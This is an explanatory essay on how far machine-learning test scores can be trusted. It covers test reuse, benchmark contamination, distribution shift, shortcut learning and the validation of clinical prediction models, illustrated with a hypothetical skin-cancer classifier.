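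The 73% set was supposed to match the original test, whose images had a selection rate of 71%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explain why it was harder. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's rate from a small number of workers, so some ambiguous images got high rates by luck, much as one of 100 guessing models gets 54%. Matching on these noisy rates let harder images in. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the rates again and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. This leaves little of the drop for reuse to explain, but it doesn't rule reuse out, because Recht and colleagues concede that an equal loss for every model would not change the rankings.

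A cleaner experiment needs two test sets drawn at random from one collection, and Kaggle's competitions had produced such pairs for years. Kaggle scores submissions on one random part of the test data during a competition and uses the other part to decide the final result. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. Gaps due to reuse were usually small even among the top submissions, often under one point of accuracy. Most competitions with large gaps had either very small test sets or a split that was not truly random, such as a contest on brain recordings in which the organisers had divided the data by person.

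This contradicts an earlier claim by Dwork's group, in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), that Kaggle's two scores frequently reveal significant overfitting. Part of the disagreement may come from participants' complaints about changes in rank. When hundreds of submissions have nearly equal scores, sampling error alone can reorder them. The systematic comparison seems the better evidence, though it covers only classification contests in which Kaggle limits how often people can submit.

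Computers can reuse data much faster than people can. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies automated searches over hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. About 60% of the searches showed no sign of overtuning, in which continued tuning leads to a worse choice. Overtuning was a much smaller problem when the searches repeatedly split the data in different ways than when they relied on a single held-out portion, which is useful for a developer with little data.

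### Why reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may be following the Ladder without knowing it. If they only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, most test results don't affect what they do next.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives another explanation, which is that researchers tend to build similar models. If two models make almost the same mistakes, testing the second adds little chance of getting a good score by luck, so testing a thousand similar models may be like testing only a few dozen different ones. Recht and colleagues did notice that the networks they tested on CIFAR-10 shared many errors.

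Having more possible answers also reduces overfitting from test set reuse, according to Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one on a yes-or-no question, but leaves 999 possibilities on ImageNet. The clinic's classifier only answers "cancerous" or "benign", so it would not have this protection.

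Recht and colleagues say that their experiments offer little evidence for favouring one explanation over another. Whichever is right, the explanations concern how people happened to work and the problems they chose, and a company that badly wants a high score can work differently.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a public ranking. Some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good, the best score among them would be about two standard errors too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead may be genuine. Votes collected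 after the company chose a variant would not have this bias. The Arena's organisers disputed parts of the study.

In the same study, Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received about 30%. When the researchers trained a model on Arena data, its win rate on a related test more than doubled. Knowing what the Arena's users tend to ask and prefer is an advantage even if no one copies a test question.

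### When the answers are in the training data

A score on 1,000 yes-or-no questions can take only 1,001 values, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information. The answers themselves carry up to 1,000 bits. Contamination is therefore potentially far worse than reuse, since it can hand over all of them at once. If a fraction c of the test questions has leaked and the model has memorised those answers perfectly, a model with true accuracy a will score

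$$c + (1-c)\,a$$

A model that answers 60% of new questions correctly will score 68% on a test if 20% of the questions leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. Adding more questions with the same share leaked narrows the margin of error around 68% but does not bring the score closer to 60%.

Test data is especially likely to leak into the training of language models because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the web, where benchmark questions and their solutions often appear. Developers can check for leaks by searching the training data for long sequences of words that also occur in the test, but this misses translations and paraphrases. Outsiders usually can't run this search because few companies publish their training data.

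Someone without access to the training data can look for signs of memorisation in the model's output. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question from MATH-500, a popular set of mathematics problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly in more than half of the cases, while a Llama model of similar size did so in about 4%. On problems published after the Qwen model's release, its completion rate fell to zero. It is hard to see how a model could complete so many questions word for word without having trained on them. Failure to complete them is much weaker evidence that a model hasn't trained on them, since a model can benefit from a text that it can't recite.

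The most direct way to measure the effect on scores is to write a new test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write about 1,200 new word problems, called GSM1k, to match a widely used older benchmark, GSM8K. To keep the difficulty similar, they compared how often people solved the problems in each test and how many steps the solutions took. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both tests. For a model with 80% accuracy, chance alone could produce a difference of about 3 points between tests of this size, so it could explain the smallest drops but is unlikely to explain the largest. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems also tended to have larger drops, as one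 would expect if they had memorised some of them.

Those models are now obsolete, but contamination has continued. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on mathematics competitions as soon as the organisers released the problems. It found strong signs of contamination in results on an American competition from 2024, although the best models also did well on new and harder problems. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, during training. Contamination can inflate a score without fully explaining it, so the size of the drop on new questions is more informative than the fact that a leak occurred.

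### Private sets, fresh questions and delayed release

Keeping the test private prevents the simplest leaks. But in the process that Brown and colleagues describe, the developer may keep revising the model and resubmitting it to the separate evaluator until the evaluator is satisfied. Each round of testing reveals something about the test set, as the attack on Kaggle shows. The test is also not fully private when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the evaluator has to send the questions there.

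Kaggle's approach protects better against reuse. Developers can try as many models as they like on one part of the test data, then commit to a single model before anyone scores it on the other part. The usual margin of error then holds for the second part, however developers used the first. But the evaluator can only do this once, because the second part is no longer unseen if the developers improve their model after seeing its final score.

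New questions address both reuse and contamination if they aren't close copies of old ones, but evaluators can't be sure they are equally difficult. Recht and colleagues carefully followed the ImageNet procedure and still produced a harder test. An evaluator can partly correct for this by also running older models on the new questions. If models that predate any leak lose five points, the new questions are probably harder, and only a larger loss by the model being tested would suggest contamination.

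Delayed release avoids the problem that a newly collected test set may differ in difficulty from the original. A benchmark's creators would collect more cases than they need, split them at random, publish one half and keep the other private for several years. If a system's scores on the two halves later differed by more than sampling error, the gap would have to come from reuse or contamination, because the random split gives both halves the same distribution. Recht and colleagues describe this as one way to test generalisation, but knew of no such hidden half for either ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Delayed release takes little extra work if the creators plan for it at the start, but it can't be added afterwards.

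The clinic should ask the company how many programs it scored on the 2,000 photographs, and whether any of the same patients appear in the training data, since two photographs of one mole are close copies even if the files differ. It can also run the program on 500 of its own photographs that have established diagnoses and that the company has never had. If the true accuracy is about 94%, the bell-curve approximation puts the result within about 2 points of that. A much lower score would be a reason not to rely on the 94%, but the clinic could not tell from it whether the test had leaked or its own patients were different.

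## Future cases that differ from the test cases

Suppose the company's classifier is right on 98% of easy photographs and 60% of hard ones, such as blurred pictures. If 10% of the test photographs are hard, it will score 94.2% (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60%). If half of the clinic's photographs are hard, it will be right on only 79% of the clinic's photographs. Even if the company drew its test photographs at random, kept them out of training and used them only once, 94.2% is the wrong figure for this clinic because the test photographs came from a population with a smaller share of hard ones.

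Distribution shift is a difference between the test cases and the cases in which a system is used. Grote and colleagues note that statistical learning theory gives no guarantees once the distribution changes, so the clinic's second inference, from the test population to its own patients, needs separate support.

### When only the mix of cases changes

If the company publishes separate accuracy figures for easy and hard photographs, the clinic can calculate the 79% by counting how many of each it has, without needing any diagnoses.

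The same correction can work case by case. Let $p_S(x)$ be the probability of an input x in the source, here the company's test population, and $p_T(x)$ its probability in the target, here the clinic. The tester multiplies the loss on each test case by an importance weight $w(x)$ before averaging:

$$\hat{R}_w(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i), \qquad w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

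In the example, the 2,000 test photographs include 1,800 easy ones with 36 mistakes and 200 hard ones with 80 mistakes. Each easy photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each hard one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted mistakes add up to 420, which is 21% of 2,000, so the estimated accuracy is 79%.

To see why this works, write $L(x)$ for the average loss on cases with input x. The expected value of the weighted average is then

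$$\sum_x p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,L(x) = \sum_x p_T(x)\,L(x) = R_T(f)$$

which is the expected error at the clinic. This calculation needs $L(x)$ to be the same in both places. It also needs the test to cover every kind of case that the clinic meets, since no weight can make up for a kind of photograph that the test population lacks.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Most of the corrected estimate depends on 200 hard photographs, so the bell-curve margin of error grows from 1.0 point to 3.4 points. Testing on about 550 photographs from the clinic would give the same margin.

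In practice, nobody knows the probability of an individual photograph, so testers sort cases into groups and assume that accuracy within each group is stable. According to Goldman and Tsotsos, a sample built up group by group is reliable only if, among other conditions, the collector knows the size of each group from a reliable source and selects cases more or less at random within it. The second condition can easily fail here, since the company's "hard" photographs might be slightly blurred and the clinic's badly blurred.

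The same sorting helps the clinic interpret a low score on 500 of its own photographs. If the program gets about 98% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, the clinic's larger share of hard photographs explains the low score. If it does clearly worse than that on either group, the clinic should suspect another cause, such as a leaked test or cases within the group that are harder than the company's. With 250 hard photographs, the margin of error for that group is about 6 percentage points.

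Reweighting fails when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. Suppose the program labels every mole with a certain appearance benign, and 10% of those moles in the company's data are cancerous, so its error rate on them is 10%. The clinic sees only patients whose family doctor was already worried, and 40% of its moles with that appearance are cancerous. If the appearance is equally common in both sets of moles, its weight is 1 and the corrected estimate stays at 10%, but the program is wrong about 40% of these moles at the clinic. The clinic can't discover this from photographs without diagnoses.

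### How cases come to differ

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, sort the changes that can degrade a model in use. One type is the natural shift, which comes from changed circumstances, such as new cameras, different lighting or a different group of patients. They cite a field study in Thailand of a program that detects diabetic eye disease. The program had matched certified eye doctors during development, but it could not grade many of the clinics' images because of poor lighting.

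In a covariate shift, only the frequency of the inputs changes, and each input has the same correct answer as before. Reweighting can correct for this, as in the example of easy and hard photographs. In a label shift, the frequency of the answers changes. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of benign moles. Two thirds of its "cancerous" answers are right where 10% of moles are cancerous, but only 15% are right where 1% of moles are cancerous. Its overall accuracy is about 95% in both places, so a clinic that looked only at accuracy would miss the difference. If cancers look the same in both places and the clinic knows how common they are, it can correct for the label shift too.

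Freiesleben and Grote illustrate label shift with COVID-19. A program trained in 2020 to diagnose the disease from symptoms would have relied on a dry cough and loss of smell, which became less common as the virus mutated. This seems a more serious change than the term "label shift" suggests. The symptoms of the disease had changed, so knowing how many people had it would not have been enough to correct the program's error rate.

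People can also cause a shift on purpose. Freiesleben and Grote describe an attacker who adds invisible noise to a picture of a harmless mole so that a classifier confidently calls it malignant. Average performance on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to the error rate on photographs chosen to fool the classifier. Using a model can also change the cases it receives, for instance when loan applicants learn which behaviour raises their score.

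No model withstands every possible change, so Freiesleben and Grote define robustness relative to a list of changes. A model's performance is robust if no change on the list lowers it by more than a stated tolerance. For the clinic, the list might include switching to its own camera and using the model on its oldest patients, with a tolerance of 3 points.

### A bound on the error in a new setting

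Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what a developer can guarantee about a new setting without making strong assumptions about how it differs from the old one. Take a class H of yes-or-no classifiers that contains the program f. Ignoring sampling error, their bound is

$$R_T(f) \le R_S(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the expected errors in the source and the target. The divergence d(S,T) measures how different the inputs look to classifiers in H. For any two classifiers in the class, compare how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair produces. The last term is the combined error of the single classifier that does best across the two settings:

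$$\lambda = \min_{g \in H}\,[R_S(g)+R_T(g)]$$

The proof is short. Call that best classifier g.

1. In the target, f can be wrong only if it disagrees with g or g is wrong. So $R_T(f)$ is at most f's rate of disagreement with g in the target plus $R_T(g)$.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate of disagreement is at most d(S,T)/2 higher than in the source.
3. In the source, f and g can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most $R_S(f)+R_S(g)$.

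Adding these up gives the bound, since $R_S(g)+R_T(g)$ is λ.

The company can estimate $R_S(f)$ from its held-out photographs. Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled photographs from both places. Roughly, the tester trains a classifier to predict which place a photograph came from, and the more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. But the published theorem also adds an allowance for sampling error. For a class with a VC dimension of 50 and a million photographs from each place, this allowance is about 15 points, so the bound is of little direct use for a neural network.

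λ is the term that nobody can estimate without correct answers from the new setting. Suppose the photographs are identical in both places but every diagnosis is reversed. A program with no errors in the source is then wrong every time in the target, although the divergence is zero. The bound remains true because λ is 1: any classifier that is right about a photograph in one place is wrong about it in the other. Real reversals are never this complete, but the example shows that a perfect test score and identical-looking inputs are together compatible with total failure.

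*Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports that λ, which developers often assume is tiny, can become substantial when they train a network to make the two settings look alike, a common way to reduce the divergence. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a method for estimating λ from some labelled cases in the new setting. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) report that there are still no guarantees for the general case in which new data differ from the training data.

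### Equal scores, different rules

A program can pass a test by using a rule that works only under the test's conditions. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify them by position rather than appearance.

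Rules based on shape, on position or on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have passed the first test. A larger test of the same kind would not have distinguished between them. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that worked well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to use the rate of pneumonia there in its predictions.

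*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. As a hypothetical example, if half the moles in a test were cancerous, and doctors had marked 90% of those and 10% of the benign ones, a program that classified moles only by whether they were marked would be 90% accurate. The same program would classify every mole as benign at a clinic that ran it before doctors marked the skin.

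In the ink example, the shortcut improves the test score because the marks reflect a doctor's judgement that the photograph alone may not contain. A developer who wants the highest score therefore has a reason to keep the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues describe a second problem, which can arise even when the best possible program uses no shortcut. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. If those models follow different rules, the one the developer gets depends on chance.

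To demonstrate this, they trained 50 image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and other chance elements of training. The held-out accuracies were almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary images gave little indication of its score on the pixelated ones.

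Pixelation lowered the average model's score by 56 points, while the choice of seed typically changed the result by two or three. Most of the loss was therefore common to all the models rather than due to underspecification. But a user who knows that one model has handled a change well can't assume that a model trained the same way with a different seed will too.

The same group trained ten versions of a program that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the seed. The versions differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The sample from the new camera was smaller, at 287 images, but chance variation due to its size was unlikely to explain the larger differences (p = 0.007). Ten versions of a classifier for skin conditions also seemed to differ in accuracy on one of the darker skin types (p = 0.03). That evidence is weaker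 because the researchers checked four skin types, and one result at this level among four is not very surprising.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a held-out score supports only a contract about average performance on future data from the same distribution. Other contracts need stress tests, which are evaluations on specially chosen inputs. The clinic could ask for accuracy by skin type, for results from a camera that the company did not use in training, or for results on pairs of photographs that differ only in whether there is ink on the skin. The paired photographs would expose the ink shortcut directly, but someone would first have to think of testing for ink.

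### What hospitals found when they checked

External validation tests a finished model on data from a place that had no part in building it. Many published results have no comparable test. *Radiology artificial intelligence* reviewed 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019 and found that 98% were retrospective, meaning they used cases collected in the past. The median study included only 460 patients.

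The best-known external validation is of a model sold by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software. The model continually scores patients' risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 7% of which involved sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model by then.

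Sepsis prediction models are usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC of Epic's model was 0.63 at Michigan, whereas Epic's documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model detected only a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

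Some of the gap between the 0.63 and Epic's figure may come from a stricter test rather than a difference in patients. The Michigan team discarded alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened, and it used a clinical definition of sepsis, while Epic relied on billing codes. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that is not clinically meaningful.

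A newer study better separates the effect of the hospital from the effect of how sepsis is defined. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems between 2023 and 2025. They ran Epic's old and new models side by side, using one clinical definition of sepsis throughout. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Its coefficients are fixed (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*), so the same formula performed very differently at different hospitals under the same definition.

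The new model did better everywhere:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the new model | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis rate among the encounters analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are correct at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites, so this time the independent results roughly matched or exceeded the developer's claims. This is probably partly because each hospital system's version had been trained further on that system's own past patients. The four hospitals were therefore in effect using different programs, and a threshold chosen at one would be wrong at another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

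Differences in sepsis rates can't explain the differences in alerts. Michigan's sepsis rate was more than twice MetroHealth's, so a larger share of its alerts should have been correct, but the share was smaller. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model locally. According to their study, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025. TechTarget reports that a review of external validations of Epic's tools, covering studies up to that month, found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model.

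### Predicting performance elsewhere

Testing at several sites shows how much performance varies between them, which a test at one site can't show, however large it is. But for predicting performance at a hospital outside the study, the relevant sample size is the number of sites. At each of the four sites, the margin of error for the AUROC was about 0.01. The four values average 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.046. If hospitals' AUROCs were random draws from a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for a fifth hospital would run from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. The 227,091 encounters do little to narrow that range, while ten more hospitals with a few thousand patients each would narrow it considerably.

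A pattern called "accuracy on the line" can also help. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on a familiar test against their accuracy on a shifted one, the points often lie close to a straight line, as they did for the original and rebuilt ImageNet tests. If results from other developers' models establish the line for a clinic, the company can use it to predict how a new model will do there. Otherwise, the clinic needs labelled cases to draw the line, and it could use those cases to test the company's model directly.

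A buyer can't use the line to choose between models with nearly equal scores. The ImageNet scores of D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers differed by no more than chance would produce, so there was almost nothing for other scores to correlate with. Their scores on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with their ImageNet scores, and the true value could plausibly be zero. This result doesn't show that the line fails for models of clearly different quality.

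Shortcuts are a more serious exception. Suppose one mole classifier does not use ink and is 90% accurate in every setting, while another relies partly on ink and scores 95% on the company's test but 70% on unmarked skin. A clinic that sees unmarked skin would get the worse model if it chose the one with the higher test score. The line holds only if the features that raise the test score are also useful in the new setting.

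A more cautious approach is to let the program decline to answer. The developer keeps every rule from some class of rules that fits all the training data, and the program answers only when all the kept rules agree. If the correct rule is among them, every answer it gives is right, whatever distribution the new cases come from. In the stars and moons example, the rules based on shape and position give different answers for a star at the top left, so the program would abstain. But in a flexible class, so many rules fit the training data that some of them will disagree about almost any new case.

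Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues developed this idea in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). Their learner may abstain on individual cases. It is guaranteed to make few errors, even if an opponent chooses the new cases, and to abstain rarely on cases like those in training. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan instead let the learner examine a batch of unlabelled new cases and either certify a low error on them or reject the batch. It must not reject a batch that comes from the training distribution. Both guarantees still assume that some rule in the class is right, or nearly right, on both the training cases and the new ones, which amounts to assuming that λ is small.

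For neural networks, a rough substitute is to train several versions with different seeds and measure how often they disagree. This can be done without knowing the correct answers. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, two versions disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs of the same kinds of object. A clinic that found a similar increase in disagreement on its own photographs would have good reason to collect diagnoses before relying on the program. Low disagreement would be less informative, since versions that all rely on ink would all classify an unmarked melanoma as benign.

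## Whether passing the test shows that the contract will be kept

The clinic's third inference is that, because the classifier is accurate, it will keep the contract the clinic cares about, which is to catch cancers without causing many needless operations. Suppose one in 200 of the moles the clinic sees is a fast-growing cancer that doctors must not miss, and the company's 2,000 photographs contain the same share, which is ten. Program A catches 95% of these cancers, while program B misses them all. On every other kind of mole, both programs are right 94.5% of the time.

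If the clinic accepts any program that scores at least 93%, A will pass about 99.8% of the time and B about 97.4%, using the bell-curve approximation. If the clinic was equally likely to have been offered either program, a pass should raise its confidence that it has A from 50% to 51%. The test is perfectly representative, but passing it gives the clinic almost no information about how the program performs on the cancer that matters most.

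B would fail a test with 200 photographs of the fast-growing cancer and 200 of harmless moles that resemble it, because it would miss all 200 cancers. The test needs the harmless moles because a program that always answered "cancerous" would otherwise pass. The mix of cases is nothing like the clinic's, so the overall score would be useless as an estimate of accuracy there.

Jacovi and colleagues describe a trustworthy evaluation scheme in two ways, joined by "or in other words", but the descriptions set different standards. One requires the test to be representative, with the right mix of cases, and the other requires it to separate capable models from inadequate ones. These standards coincide when the contract is a certain average accuracy and the test is large, because a model well below that average will then almost always score too low. For other contracts, a test can meet one standard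 without meeting the other, and they acknowledge in a footnote that a test for unfair treatment of a group may have to differ from a test of general performance.

The clinic needs both kinds of test. If the special test showed that a program misses 10% of the fast-growing cancers, the clinic would still need to know how common those cancers are to work out how often the program will miss one. If one mole in 200 is of this kind, the program will miss about one such cancer in every 2,000 moles.

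### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed the idea behind discriminating tests, which she calls severe testing. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) restates her two principles. According to the weak principle, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was practically incapable of finding flaws in the claim. According to the strong principle, a claim gains support when a test that was highly capable of finding flaws in it finds few or none. The weak principle alone rules out the 93% pass mark as evidence about the fast-growing cancer.

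Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth. Let p be the user's confidence before the test that the model is capable, a the chance that a capable model passes, and b the chance that an inadequate one does. Then:

$$P(\text{capable}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

With even odds beforehand and a capable model that passes 95% of the time, the results are:

| Chance that an inadequate model passes | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
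|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% |

Failing a lenient test is quite informative, because a capable model would rarely fail it, but passing it is not. Making a test harder helps only if capable models can still pass. If they pass 10% of the time and inadequate models pass 5% of the time, a pass raises confidence that a model is capable from 50% to just 67%.

Nobody knows b, because "inadequate" covers many possible models, and some will pass more easily than others. The tester can estimate b roughly by running programs known to be bad. For example, the company could train a program on photographs with the mole cut out, leaving only the surrounding skin, ink marks and lighting. If that program also scored above 93%, a pass would be weak evidence that any program had learned to recognise cancer.

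*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies Mayo's idea in a similar way. It treats the claim that an algorithm predicts its intended target as a scientific hypothesis, and proposes a test that would very probably catch an algorithm that predicts something else.

### Testing one ability at a time

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, developed a method called CheckList for building discriminating tests of language programs. The tester lists the abilities that a task needs, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. Their examples include programs that judge whether a customer's message is positive or negative:

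- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. "I didn't love the food" should come out as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline. The answer should stay the same.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its rating more positive.

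Invariance and directional tests don't require knowing the right answers. The clinic could rotate its photographs and count how often the classifier's output changes, even before the diagnoses are known.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested a program based on the language model BERT that was right on 92.7% of held-out sentences. It failed 74.0% of the cases in a test where a neutral phrase separates the negation from the praise, as in "I don't think, given my history with airplanes, that this is an amazing staff". A program based on a related model, RoBERTa, was right on 94.8% of held-out sentences and failed 30.2% of the same cases. The two programs differed by about two points in held-out accuracy but by about 44 points in their failure rates on this test. Three commercial services failed nearly every case.

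These programs are long obsolete, but the experiment shows how many faults a program can have despite a good held-out score. In a separate user study, a team that had already tested its commercial program extensively found new bugs with CheckList.

A failure breaks the contract only if the contract covers that case. The BERT program also failed on 94.6% of a set of neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian". But it gave only a probability that a sentence was positive, and the researchers counted middling probabilities as neutral. A user who only needs to sort praise from complaints could ignore that result.

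Contrast sets test whether a model's boundary between one answer and another is in the right place. According to *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), experts build them by making close variants of ordinary test cases. A skin specialist might pair a photograph of a harmless mole with the most similar photograph of a cancer she can find. Experts make contrast sets without any particular model in mind, unlike an attacker who adds invisible noise to fool one classifier.

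The score on a contrast set is an upper bound on how well the model's dividing line matches the true one near the original cases. A wrong answer proves a mismatch, but even a model with a perfect score may fail on variants that nobody tried.

Specialised tests also become less severe if the developer trains on similar cases. A company could generate thousands of negated sentences from one template and train its program on them. The program might then pass the negation test by recognising the template. An inadequate program would be more likely to pass, so passing would be weaker evidence that the program is adequate.

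### Five inferences from a benchmark score

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out how far a benchmark score can support broader conclusions. They borrow their method from educational testing, where examiners have long had to justify what they conclude from a pupil's marks. A user states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the score, collects evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Their five inferences overlap with the clinic's but divide the route differently:

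| Inference | What it concludes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on new cases from the same distribution | Independent test data, i.i.d. cases and enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It would score about the same on other relevant benchmarks | Stable performance across related problems and data; scores on one metric that are informative about others |
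| Conceptualisation | It would do as well at the task that the benchmark stands for | A benchmark that captures the essentials of the task, data that cover its categories, and a metric that reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do much better | Diverse models, enough data, and measurements of all the relevant features |
| Decision | Someone should act on the score in a certain way | A decision rule that reflects what is at stake, is fair to subgroups and has no harmful wider effects |

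Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet. Between 2010 and 2015, the error rate of the best programs in its annual contest fell from 28.2% to 3.57%, and many researchers took this as progress in image classification generally. Freiesleben and Zezulka find the generalisation inference well supported, though they worry somewhat about reuse of the test set.

Extrapolation is harder to defend. Scores drop sharply on other collections of images, as they did on the rebuilt ImageNet test, but the models' rankings are much more stable. In one study, 16 models ranked in almost exactly the same order on ImageNet as on other image-classification tasks. In another, six learning algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers trained them on a different collection, ImageNot.

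The contest's metric also weakens the conceptualisation inference. A program was allowed five answers per image and got full marks if one of them matched the label. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, it could add "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" to the right answer without losing marks. A program whose only answers were two other breeds of schnauzer got no marks. About a fifth of the images also have more than one plausible label, and the gains from one model to the next shrank when experts allowed several labels per image.

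Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how accurate they will be elsewhere. That may be enough for engineers who want to know whether a new method is an improvement. The clinic can use a ranking to decide which of ten classifiers to try first, but it also needs to know whether that classifier is accurate enough to rely on, since all ten may be bad.

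For the predictability inference, Jacovi and colleagues require a bad result to imply that the capability is missing. A contest in sociology shows how this can go wrong. Researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as their school grades, from a long-running survey of American families. The best score for any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The low scores were partly due to gaps in the survey, so they don't establish that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Researchers who interviewed 40 of the families found relevant facts that the survey had missed. One girl, for example, had done better than predicted thanks to strong support from people outside her immediate family.

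### What language-model benchmarks measure

The conceptualisation inference is especially hard to make about language models, because developers often want to claim an ability such as "reasoning". Social scientists call such a quantity a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which anyone can measure directly. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are good evidence about the construct.

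One standard check is whether tests of the same ability agree with each other (convergent validity). Another is whether they agree more with each other than with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If models' scores on mathematics tests correlated as strongly with their scores on history quizzes as with their scores on other mathematics tests, the mathematics tests might be measuring something more general than mathematical ability.

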